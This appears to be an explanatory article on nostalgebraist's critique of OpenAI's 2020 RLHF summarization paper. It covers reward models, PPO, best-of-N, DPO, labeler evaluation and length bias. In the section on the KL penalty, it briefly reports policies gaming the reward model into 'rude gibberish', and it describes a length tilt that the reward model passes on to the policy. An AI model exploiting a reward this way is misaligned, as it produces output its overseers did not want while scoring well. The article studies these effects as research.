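# nostalgebraist's critique of OpenAI's "Learning to summarize from human feedback"

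## What did OpenAI's experiment do, and what did nostalgebraist object to?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare pairs of outputs, one model learns to predict their choices, and a second model learns to write text that the first model scores highly. In September 2020, the AI company OpenAI reported that RLHF had produced summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to those written by the posters. Within days, the blogger nostalgebraist published a critique, "on 'learning to summarize'", on the forum LessWrong. Nostalgebraist asked which parts of OpenAI's procedure were necessary and whether the human evaluation proved as much as it seemed to.

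### The experiment

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) first criticizes the usual way of fitting a language model to a task, which is to train it to imitate human examples. This treats a made-up fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error, and it pushes the model to copy bad examples along with good ones. The team wanted to train on quality as people judge it. They picked summarization because the standard automatic metric, ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, tracks people's judgments poorly.

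Reddit users often end a long post with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary in a sentence or two. The team filtered an existing collection of about three million such posts down to 123,169. They kept only posts whose TL;DR was 24 to 48 tokens long, a token being the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step. This limits how much length can affect judgments of quality. These TL;DRs are the reference summaries. About two thirds of the posts are about relationships, which is a narrow range of topics, but the obvious alternative, a standard set of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, had a worse flaw. People preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary, so a model could do well by copying.

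The models followed the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, and the main ones had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters. OpenAI first trained each model to predict the next token in a large body of web text and books, then trained it further to predict the reference summaries. The result is the supervised baseline, which was trained only by imitation.

OpenAI then hired about 80 contractors, called labelers, and paid them by the hour to compare summaries. A labeler first wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean without having seen the post, then marked on a nine-point scale which was better and how sure they were. The team trained the labelers, checked their agreement with the researchers throughout, and gathered 64,832 comparisons. The summaries came from the references, supervised models and earlier rounds of the experiment.

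From these comparisons the team trained a reward model. They took a copy of the supervised baseline and added a "linear head", a single layer that turns the network's internal state into one number, $r(x,y)$, for a post $x$ and a summary $y$. For each comparison the training loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

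(The paper's formula omits the minus sign that a loss to be minimized needs.) The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If one summary scores 1 point above another, $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring summary. If the labeler does, the loss is about 0.31. If the labeler picks the other one, the loss is about 1.31, and training narrows the gap or reverses it. Only differences between scores matter, so the team could shift the scale to make the reference summaries average zero.

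The last stage trains the policy, the model that writes the summaries. It starts as another copy of the supervised baseline. It writes a summary token by token, the reward model scores the finished text, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring texts more probable. The policy went through a million such episodes, which took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7B model.

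The policy does not receive the raw score. The full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the probability that the policy gives the summary and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ the probability that the supervised baseline gives it. The second term is the KL penalty. It grows as the policy comes to favor texts that the baseline would hardly ever write. In the main runs $\beta$ was 0.05, and the logarithm averaged about 14 for the finished 6.7B policy, so the typical deduction was 0.7 points. The penalty keeps the policy from settling on one stock answer, and it keeps the summaries close to the kind the reward model has learned to judge. With too little of it, policies drift into rude gibberish that the reward model loves, and nostalgebraist closed the post with some specimens.

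A reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, one samples N summaries from an unchanged model, here the supervised baseline with some randomness in its choices, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Stiennon and colleagues generated some of the summaries for their comparisons this way.

Labelers compared the finished policies' summaries with the references on posts held out of training. They preferred the 1.3B policy's summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7B policy reached about 70%, though part of its lead came from writing longer summaries. Labelers also graded summaries on a seven-point scale, and gave the 6.7B policy the top overall mark 45% of the time, against 20% for its supervised baseline and 23% for the references. The largest improvement was in coverage, or how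 much of the post's important information the summary included. The policies also wrote good summaries of news articles without being trained on news summaries.

OpenAI cautioned that beating the reference summaries probably doesn't mean reaching human level, since people can write better summaries than a Reddit user's TL;DR. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the basic result outside OpenAI. They rebuilt the pipeline from scratch on openly available models and again found large gains that grew with model size. They also listed more than 20 implementation details, which suggests how complicated the procedure is.

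### The critique

nostalgebraist came to the paper with practical experience of similar machinery. In *interpreting GPT*, a LessWrong post from 2020, nostalgebraist introduced the "logit lens", which takes the step GPT uses to turn its final layer into a prediction and applies it to the layers before, to see what the model would have guessed partway through. Researchers later built on it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), though they found the original unreliable on some models. nostalgebraist also ran a Tumblr bot that drafted several candidate posts and let a "selector" model choose among them by predicting how readers would respond. That is close to best-of-N, with Tumblr's readers in place of hired labelers.

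Someone linked OpenAI's paper on LessWrong on 7 September 2020, and nostalgebraist replied with a list of criticisms. nostalgebraist reported having no strong reaction to the paper either way, and said the criticisms were just the most interesting thing to write down. nostalgebraist published the critique, an expanded version of that comment, on 12 September 2020.

The critique's central claim is that OpenAI's method joins two "almost unrelated" ideas. The first is to collect people's choices between samples and tune the model toward them in some way. The second is a technique for making a model produce whole texts that score highly on any chosen function. Ordinary training grades a language model on every token, but a score for a complete summary doesn't show which words were responsible for it. Reinforcement learning gets around this by training the model to choose each token for its effect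 on the final score. This step doesn't require human preferences, and researchers had already used reinforcement learning to raise ROUGE scores, which involve no labelers. Best-of-N, conversely, uses the labelers' choices without reinforcement learning.

On this view, only the reward model connects the two halves. It also explains how the experiment was feasible, which had puzzled nostalgebraist at first. Training the policy required a million scores, far more than people could supply, so the reward model produced them after learning from fewer than 65,000 comparisons.

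Nostalgebraist slightly overstates the separation in calling the two sides "totally separate" in this paper. Each policy did train against a fixed reward model. But by Stiennon and colleagues' breakdown, roughly 14,700 comparisons, a little under a quarter, include at least one summary written by an earlier PPO policy, so some reinforcement learning had gone into the final reward model before the final policy existed. The distinction between the two kinds of problem is still sound, but it describes the history of this dataset less well.

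Most of the post's objections lean on that distinction:

- The paper reports the success of the whole pipeline, so a reader cannot tell how much credit belongs to a good reward model and how much to reinforcement learning.
- GPT-2 and GPT-3 already wrote impressive text after plain next-token training, which made nostalgebraist doubt that good text requires reinforcement learning, with its high cost and instability.
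- Many mistakes sit in particular tokens, such as the wrong name for a capital city, and labelers could have marked those tokens directly instead of passing one verdict on the whole text.
- As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the people who judged the final summaries were the same people whose choices had trained the reward model, so their approval might show only that the policy had learned their tastes.
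- The paper makes much of clear instructions and close contact with labelers, but anyone who has run an annotation project knows that these pay off, and what set OpenAI apart was the money to do it properly.

nostalgebraist also raises a more tentative doubt about the reward model's design, while admitting that it might not matter. The linear head reads from the network's last layer, which a language model uses to predict the next token. Judging a summary is a very different task, so training might have to overwrite what the later layers do to make room for more useful information from earlier ones. nostalgebraist would have tried a learned mixture of several layers, based on results from the Tumblr bot. The bot's selector read from layers 8 and 24 of a 42-layer model, and versions that read from near the middle had done far better than versions that did not.

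Later work gives this hunch mixed support. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, a linear probe on an earlier layer beat a probe on the last layer at every model size. The experiments in *BaseReward* (2025) point to the head itself as the weakness, since a single linear layer gave the worst results of the designs tested and two layers with a nonlinear function gave the best. But *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a policy's internal states separate preferred from rejected answers more sharply in deeper layers. The reward models in *CRISP* (2026) still use the old design, with a linear head on top of the network that gives the score at the last token.

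How well the advice applies depends largely on whether the rest of the network can change. The bot's selector read from a frozen model, so the layers couldn't adapt to its task, and the same is true of a probe. OpenAI trained the reward model's network along with its head, as the *CRISP* team did, so the later layers could stop predicting tokens and learn to judge summaries. The advice therefore looks good for anyone reading preferences out of a frozen model, but it is much less clear that using the last layer hurt OpenAI's reward model.

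nostalgebraist accepted the headline result, granting that the method "apparently works", at least for this task and with OpenAI's resources. That concession means less if the objection about the labelers is right and they were mostly recognizing their own preferences in the policy's summaries. In that case, the experiment shows that a model trained on people's tastes will satisfy those people, and nostalgebraist thought only the opposite result would be news.

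## Do the ratings show better summaries, or only agreement with the labelers?

A fair test of a trained model uses data that wasn't used to train it. OpenAI set aside Reddit posts for testing, but it doesn't seem to have reserved any labelers just for testing. In *on learning to summarize*, nostalgebraist called this "a variant of 'evaluating on training data'".

### The labelers and the researchers

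nostalgebraist appears to be right about who did the judging. Stiennon and colleagues credit the main results to "our labelers", and they describe no separate panel for the final evaluation. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the announcement of the paper, refers only to "humans". The phrase "separate set of human evaluators" does occur once in the paper, but it concerns a side test in which labelers edited summaries to improve them and other labelers judged the edits. New people joined during the project, so some of the final judges may have supplied few training comparisons. The team doesn't report their verdicts separately.

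The policy is unlikely to have learned the quirks of individual labelers. OpenAI usually collected one judgment per comparison, and the reward model's input did not identify the labeler. Labelers agreed 72% of the time in the training data. Where their tastes conflict, one model cannot match them all, so it mostly learns the preferences they share. The more serious worry is that OpenAI taught the labelers to prefer a style that other readers wouldn't like.

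OpenAI defends the ratings by pointing to how often labelers and researchers agreed. In the evaluation behind the headline result, labelers chose the same summary as researchers 73% of the time, and agreed with each other just as often. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. On summaries from the 1.3B supervised baseline, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with labelers 77% of the time, so much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, and about 95% of the time after discussing the comparison.

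The copying rates in OpenAI's 2020 experiment are evidence against a repeat of an earlier failure. In its 2019 project on the same approach, labelers favored summaries that copied from the source, the model learned to copy, and the researchers thought the results fairly poor. In 2020, the 6.7B policy copied slightly less than its supervised baseline. Of the word pairs in its summaries, 46.0% appeared in the same order in the post, compared with 48.9% for the baseline. The 1.3B policy copied slightly more than its own baseline.

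But agreement with the researchers is weak evidence of which summaries anyone outside the project, such as an ordinary Reddit reader, would prefer, because OpenAI trained and selected the labelers to agree. New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. OpenAI kept those who passed a threshold for speed and agreement, gave them regular feedback, and dismissed the lowest performers. The researchers had also defined the task as writing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", so the 73% agreement rate mainly shows that the labelers had learned the researchers' standard.

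nostalgebraist's remark that such care over labelers is good practice and no discovery seems fair. In the LessWrong discussion *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter named the importance of data quality as one of the paper's main lessons, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Between 2019 and 2020 OpenAI moved to larger models, collected its comparisons in big batches and managed its labelers more closely, all at once.

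Stiennon and colleagues report mixed results. Taking the most common verdict of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But the reward model did not improve when the team dropped the labelers who agreed least with the researchers, and it got worse when they dropped low-confidence judgments. In practice, OpenAI chose a larger set of comparisons over a cleaner one.

### Judges who supplied no training data

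Two years later, OpenAI ran a more direct test on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that a second group of labelers, who produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training labelers did. OpenAI hired this second group without the screening test, which included agreement with the researchers among its criteria, so it had selected them less heavily for sharing its standards.

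In a second experiment, the team split the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group. The models correctly predicted the choices of unseen labelers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices they had trained on. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing when tested on new labelers.

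This is good evidence that RLHF does more than fit a model to the tastes of the particular people who supplied the data. It is weaker evidence against the model having learned tastes that all the labelers shared, because the new labelers came from the same vendors as the old ones and everyone in the five-way split had passed the screening. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They also write that they aligned the model to the preferences of a particular set of people, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, whose judgments depended partly on the instructions and on who was paying them. Only about 4% of the requests in their data were for summaries.

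A small study at Stanford comes closer to the original question. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues trained models on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, starting from the open model GPT-J. They then asked about 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, which of two summaries better gave a post's most important points. The volunteers preferred the PPO policy's summary to the supervised model's in 57% of 122 judgments. The 95% margin of error is about nine points either way, which is just wide enough to allow for no difference.

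OpenAI's own figures imply a bigger win. Its 6.7B policy beat the reference summaries about 70% of the time, and its 13B supervised model beat them 43% of the time. Under the formula OpenAI used for its reward model, these rates imply that the policy would win about 76% of direct comparisons with that supervised model. The Stanford volunteers may have had different tastes from OpenAI's labelers. But Rafailov and colleagues' PPO policy was probably also weaker than OpenAI's, since it beat the references only 57% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge. Separating the two explanations would require showing OpenAI's original summaries to outsiders.

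### The weak baseline

Even with outside judges, the comparison would have been uneven. The supervised baseline imitated TL;DRs that Reddit users had written for free, while the RLHF policy learned from thousands of hours of paid, closely managed labeling. Stiennon and colleagues accept in an appendix that a fair comparison would have had labelers spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, then trained a model to imitate them. They ruled this out as "prohibitively expensive". The experiment therefore shows that RLHF on good data beats imitation of mediocre data, but not how much of the gain came from the method.

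nostalgebraist wanted to know how far one could close the gap by adding the labelers' annotations to the Reddit data "in some way" and sticking to supervised learning. The simplest way is to train on the summaries that labelers preferred. Rafailov and colleagues tried this and found no significant improvement over the ordinary supervised model, again with GPT-4 as the judge. One likely reason is that the winner of a pair may only be the better of two middling summaries, and imitation makes no use of the loser.

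A model trained on commissioned summaries would be a stronger baseline, and InstructGPT's results give some idea of how it might have done. InstructGPT's supervised baseline was trained on answers that the labelers wrote for about 13,000 prompts, so it had many examples to learn from of what they considered good work. InstructGPT still beat it 73.4% of the time, but with a much larger data budget. It started as a supervised model of this kind and was then trained further using rankings of four to nine answers to each of 33,000 more prompts. Comparisons clearly added something to demonstrations, but OpenAI didn't test how much spending the same money on more demonstrations would have helped.

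Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter did hold the budget fixed in *Balancing the Budget* (2025). For several tasks, including Reddit summaries, they trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 100 to 20,000 examples and varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. Above that, the best mixtures were mostly comparisons. On summarization, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations.

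OpenAI had almost 65,000 comparisons, so this result favors its choice of data. But it isn't quite the missing experiment. The demonstrations were again the original Reddit TL;DRs, and the main analysis treats a demonstration as costing the same as a comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use reinforcement learning, and used GPT-4o as the judge. A model trained on tens of thousands of carefully written summaries might do much better than one trained on TL;DRs, but the researchers didn't have such summaries to test.

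The news results show how much the choice of baseline matters. OpenAI's labelers rated summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from 1 to 7 for overall quality. T5, in the second row, is an existing language model that had also received supervised training on news summaries.

| Summary | Average length (characters) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
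| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7B supervised model, trained on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7B RLHF policy, trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B supervised baseline, trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |

nostalgebraist pointed out that the models which lost to the RLHF policy on news had seen no data from the labelers, so it was no surprise that the labelers found flaws in them. But neither of the news-trained models had seen any such data either, and both scored higher than the policy. The labelers, then, did not automatically favor the model trained on their choices. A relevant set of examples to imitate was worth more to them, at least when it also came with longer summaries.

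Stiennon and colleagues suggest that the policy would have scored even higher if it had written longer summaries. Among its news summaries, an extra 100 characters went with an extra 0.87 points. Extending that trend to 300-character summaries would give a score of about 6.3, above T5's. That is a big extrapolation because the policy's summaries varied by only about 30 characters around their average length.

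The score for the first three sentences worried the team, so they checked the judgments by hand. Out of 143 cases, they found 20 in which labelers preferred the article's opening to the reference by three points or more. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for people who had already read the headline. The labelers had good reasons for marking them down, which supports their judgment but makes beating the reference summaries less impressive.

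### Length

Stiennon and colleagues also raise a problem that the post doesn't mention. Their policies learned to write summaries near the top of the permitted range of 24 to 48 tokens, because labelers tended to prefer longer ones. To estimate how much this mattered, the team fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. It can be written as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(a_A - a_B + \gamma \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right),$$

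where $a_A$ and $a_B$ stand for the quality of the two policies, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $\gamma$ is the weight that labelers put on length. Setting the lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves an estimate of how often $A$ would win at the same length. On this estimate, the 6.7B policy's win rate against the references drops by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length accounts for about a third of the gap between the RLHF and supervised models of that size.

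The policy keeps its advantage in the regression, but the regression doesn't separate padding from content. Labelers were told to reward summaries that covered the important information, and a 45-token summary has room for more of it than a 25-token one. Some of the five points may therefore be a real improvement. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two effects in automated judges by comparing an answer with an expanded version that is no better, and then a complete answer with a cut one. A judge that goes only by length picks the longer text both times. Three of the models tested tended to favor the expanded answers, while Claude slightly favored the unexpanded ones and still recognized the complete answers 96% of the time.

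OpenAI never gave its labelers that test, but the edited summaries come fairly close. When an edit had improved a summary by making it longer, other labelers preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the edit had made it shorter. The 6.7B reward model's figures were 89.2% and 66.0%, so it undervalued good cuts more than people did. (These numbers come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people on the shorter edits.) Training a policy against this reward model therefore encouraged longer summaries than the labelers themselves would have wanted. The labelers weren't simply picking the longer text, though, since they preferred the longer of two summaries from the 6.7B supervised model only about 57% of the time.

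It is harder to establish whether people in general overrate long answers. *AudioJudge* (2025) cites a 2023 study for the claim that both humans and language models prefer the longer of two answers with equal content. Most of the newer work compares machines' choices with people's. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, GPT-4o's choice differed from the human one in 419 test cases, and in 248 of them it had picked a long answer over the concise one that people preferred. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses by 11.3 points more than humans did, while two small models favored them slightly less than humans did. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no such bias in 21 automated judges, though it used only one set of instructions and one measure of length. Studies that take human choices as the standard can't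 detect a bias that humans share, so they don't show how much OpenAI's labelers overvalued length.

Reward models differ just as much. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers to school mathematics problems. One picked the correct answer 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one and 49.5% of the time when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the correct answer was concise. The tilt toward length in OpenAI's reward model is therefore specific to that model and its data, and RLHF need not always produce it.

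Much of the later evidence on Reddit summaries relies on automated judges. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they wrote a second prompt that also asked which summary was more concise. In the comparison where human volunteers chose the supervised model's summaries over PPO's 43% of the time, GPT-4 chose them 27% of the time with the first prompt and 32% with the second, so it rated PPO more favorably than people did with either prompt. GPT-4o's verdicts in *Balancing the Budget* could be skewed in a similar way, although its prompt also asked for concise summaries.

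## Was reinforcement learning needed?

Even if the RLHF policy's summaries were better by anyone's standard, reinforcement learning may not be the reason. nostalgebraist argued that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would not have worked if good text generally required reinforcement learning. Next-token training is also so much more efficient that it made models of their size possible. "As always, you never want to be doing RL," nostalgebraist concluded, so using it requires a specific reason.

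Stiennon and colleagues give three faults of imitation as their reason for using reinforcement learning. It doesn't distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice of synonym, it copies bad examples, and it suffers from "distributional shift". In training, a model always continues text that a person wrote, but when it writes a summary it continues its own words, so one slip can lead to more. nostalgebraist accepted that these faults could be real but didn't see how they justified reinforcement learning. Labelers could mark made-up facts directly. Bad data is as much a problem for comparisons, which is why OpenAI managed its labelers closely. Any method that trains on the model's own samples could address the shift.

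This is a fair criticism of the paper's introduction, and it matters more because reinforcement learning took so much compute and memory. The 6.7B run took about 320 GPU-days and involved four networks of that size: the policy, the reward model, the supervised baseline for the KL penalty, and a value function that predicts the final score from a half-written summary. OpenAI tried merging the value function with the policy to save memory, but the merged network earned clearly lower rewards.

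nostalgebraist also mentioned that the writer Gwern had tried OpenAI's approach and found the reinforcement learning frustrating and unstable. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. A commenter in the thread who had used OpenAI's earlier code to generate music put the failure down to the reward model, which hadn't picked up the subtle qualities they wanted.

### Best-of-N against PPO

Best-of-N uses the reward model without any reinforcement learning, so comparing it with PPO is a natural test of whether reinforcement learning was needed. Stiennon and colleagues made this comparison but gave it only a few sentences in an appendix. Average reward rises with a larger N in best-of-N and with a smaller KL penalty in PPO. When the two methods had equal average reward, labelers judged their summaries similar in quality. The team marked this result "not shown" and gave no figures, although it is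 the paper's most direct evidence on nostalgebraist's question.

PPO did move further from the supervised baseline to reach the same reward. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, the average of the log-ratio in the KL penalty. For best-of-N it has a simple formula. Suppose one ranks everything the baseline might write about a post by its reward, from $u=0$ for the worst to $u=1$ for the best. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of $N$ samples lands at $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$, which is concentrated near the top. Ignoring ties, the divergence is

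$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N=64$ this is $4.16 - 0.98$, or about 3.2. The final PPO policies reached 14 for the 6.7B model and 18 for the 1.3B model. Best-of-N would need more than three million samples per summary to reach 14.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI ran best-of-64 against earlier reward models. The largest N it reports is 2,048, which gives a divergence of only 6.6. Best-of-N did as well as PPO wherever their rewards overlapped, but the paper doesn't show whether best-of-N could have reached the rewards of the final PPO policies.

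PPO's clearer advantage is that the finished policy takes less computation to use. Best-of-64 has to generate and score 64 summaries for each request, while a trained policy generates one. The policy generated a million summaries during training, and best-of-64 would generate that many in 15,625 requests. The saving makes PPO a sensible choice for a popular product, but it doesn't show that good summaries depend on reinforcement learning.

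### Training on the comparisons directly

At the end of the post, nostalgebraist wished that one could "just train on the preferences directly". Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does almost exactly that. It starts from the same goal as OpenAI's PPO runs, a high reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the supervised baseline. Mathematicians can write down the best possible policy for this goal:

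$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This policy shifts the baseline's probabilities toward summaries with high rewards. With OpenAI's $\beta$ of 0.05, if one summary scores 0.1 points higher than another, its odds relative to the other increase by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require scoring every possible summary of the post, so the formula is impractical to use directly.

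Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term depends on the post but not on the summary. A reward model's training loss uses only the difference between the scores of two summaries of the same post, so the term cancels. Putting the new expression into that loss, with the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$, gives

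$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right).$$

The policy's own probabilities now replace the reward model's scores. At the start the policy equals the baseline, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance that the labeler prefers either summary is 50%. Training then makes the chosen summary more probable relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. It doesn't require generating summaries from the policy or fitting a value function.

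Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on OpenAI's comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the references about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. DPO's best result was also better than best-of-N's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments, a margin that chance alone would rarely produce. GPT-4 preferred them less often, 54% of the time when the prompt included a request for concise summaries and 47% when it did not. On news articles, which neither policy had been trained on, DPO beat the references 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

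PPO could probably have performed better here, but DPO had hardly any tuning either, and it is far simpler to run. DPO also resembles the supervised alternative that nostalgebraist asked for. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone had barely helped. DPO also uses a supervised-style loss on a fixed dataset, but it learns from the rejected summaries too, and that was enough to match or beat this PPO policy.

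### Fresh samples

Later experiments give stronger evidence for the other side. They compare offline training, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, with online training, in which the policy keeps generating new outputs and a reward model or similar judge ranks them. DPO is normally offline and PPO is online, but they differ in many other ways, so isolating the effect of new outputs requires keeping the loss the same and changing only the source of the comparisons.

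*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training on four datasets, including OpenAI's summary comparisons. A large preference model, used in place of people, labeled the data and judged the results. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave better outputs, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was among the widest on OpenAI's summaries.

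The team then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. On most of the datasets this hardly helped, even though the new policy saw the same examples. The online policy's advantage therefore can't come only from a wider range of data. A policy seems to benefit from feedback on the kind of text it is currently likely to write.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found a similar gap on the same summaries. They used the DPO loss for both offline and online training. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the policy was trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, whether they used all of the comparisons or only a fraction. A round of online training with no new human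 data also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

This is puzzling, because the reward model was trained on the same comparisons as offline DPO, so it can't contain any information about people's preferences that the comparisons lack. Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions both methods produce the same policy. They explain the gap by arguing that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple judge from limited data, and online training then searches only for policies that score well with that judge. Offline training has to learn to write summaries directly from the comparisons, which is harder.

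They tested this by removing the difference in difficulty. On two-word summaries, online training gained only about one point. It gained nothing when the reward was ROUGE, which is hard for a reward model to learn because it depends on the wording of a particular reference summary. On ordinary summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries about as well as a full-sized one. These results don't prove the explanation, but alternatives, such as a larger supply of training prompts, did worse in their tests.

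Neither study used human judges for these comparisons, and automated judges have their own biases. Swamy and colleagues partly addressed this by also measuring how well the policies fit the original comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the baseline. A round of online training improved that score too.

How much this weakens nostalgebraist's argument depends on what counts as reinforcement learning. Neither experiment used PPO or a value function, so the results don't show that OpenAI needed either. They do support using a separate reward model, which nostalgebraist would have liked to avoid, and fresh samples from the policy. For summaries, the evidence suggests that one can drop PPO with little loss of quality, but that training only on old comparisons produces somewhat worse results.

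### Tasks with checkable answers

A general rule of never using reinforcement learning has aged badly. Swamy and colleagues point out that developers used it to train OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two models that work through problems at length before answering. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a supply chain of companies building reinforcement learning environments where models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel was skeptical of the approach, but the labs were clearly investing heavily in it.

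Most of this growth is in tasks unlike OpenAI's summarization. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, so the reward doesn't have to come from a model of people's preferences. There may be no human-written example of the reasoning to imitate, and a model can make as many attempts as its developers can pay for. nostalgebraist was writing about text that people judge by reading it, produced by models that were already fluent. The success of reinforcement learning on checkable problems refutes the slogan, but it is little evidence about whether summarization needed reinforcement learning.

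### Marking the bad tokens

nostalgebraist also questioned whether labelers should be judging whole summaries at all. If a model writes "Portland, the capitol of France", a labeler could simply select the wrong tokens, and training could make them less probable in that context. OpenAI's labelers instead gave a verdict on the whole text. The reward model then had to work out what they disliked, and the policy had to work out which tokens were responsible. nostalgebraist thought it "needlessly convoluted" to translate a preference about tokens into a preference about texts and back again.

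A commenter replied that this was OpenAI's design with a horizon of one step. The horizon is the number of steps over which training assigns credit for a reward. With horizon $h$, the token at step $t$ gets credit for

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+h-1},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that arrives at step $t$. nostalgebraist agreed that some versions of the proposal would look like reinforcement learning with $h=1$, but pointed out that the rewards would have to change too. In OpenAI's setup the reward model's score arrives only at the end. If one shortened the horizon and changed nothing else, $G_t$ would be zero for every token but the last. The policy would write exactly like the original model until the final token, which would get all the credit or blame. With a labeler's mark on each token, a horizon of one makes sense. The commenter accepted this.

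Even in the Portland example, which word is wrong depends on the passage. The mistake is "France" if the passage is about Oregon and "Portland" if it is about France, but in the second case nobody can tell that "Portland" is wrong until the rest of the phrase appears. (A strict labeler might also mark "capitol", which is a building.) nostalgebraist's argument assumed that one can often identify a bad token from the text before it. That is true of many factual errors, but not all.

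Omissions are a bigger problem. In one post from OpenAI's data, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, she worries about crying in front of her future mother-in-law, and she is having trouble with her bridal party. One model summary covers only her fear of breaking down in tears and causing offense. Stiennon and colleagues call it entirely accurate but say that it misses the essence of the post. Four of seven labelers preferred a summary that covered more but contained an error. A labeler marking tokens would find nothing false in the accurate summary. They could mark where it ends too early, but the mark wouldn't show what to add. OpenAI's policies improved most in coverage, so token marks alone would have missed much of what the labelers cared about.

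OpenAI's reward model also detected local errors better than nostalgebraist feared. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7B reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. Training on judgments of whole summaries had taught it to detect errors of just a few words.

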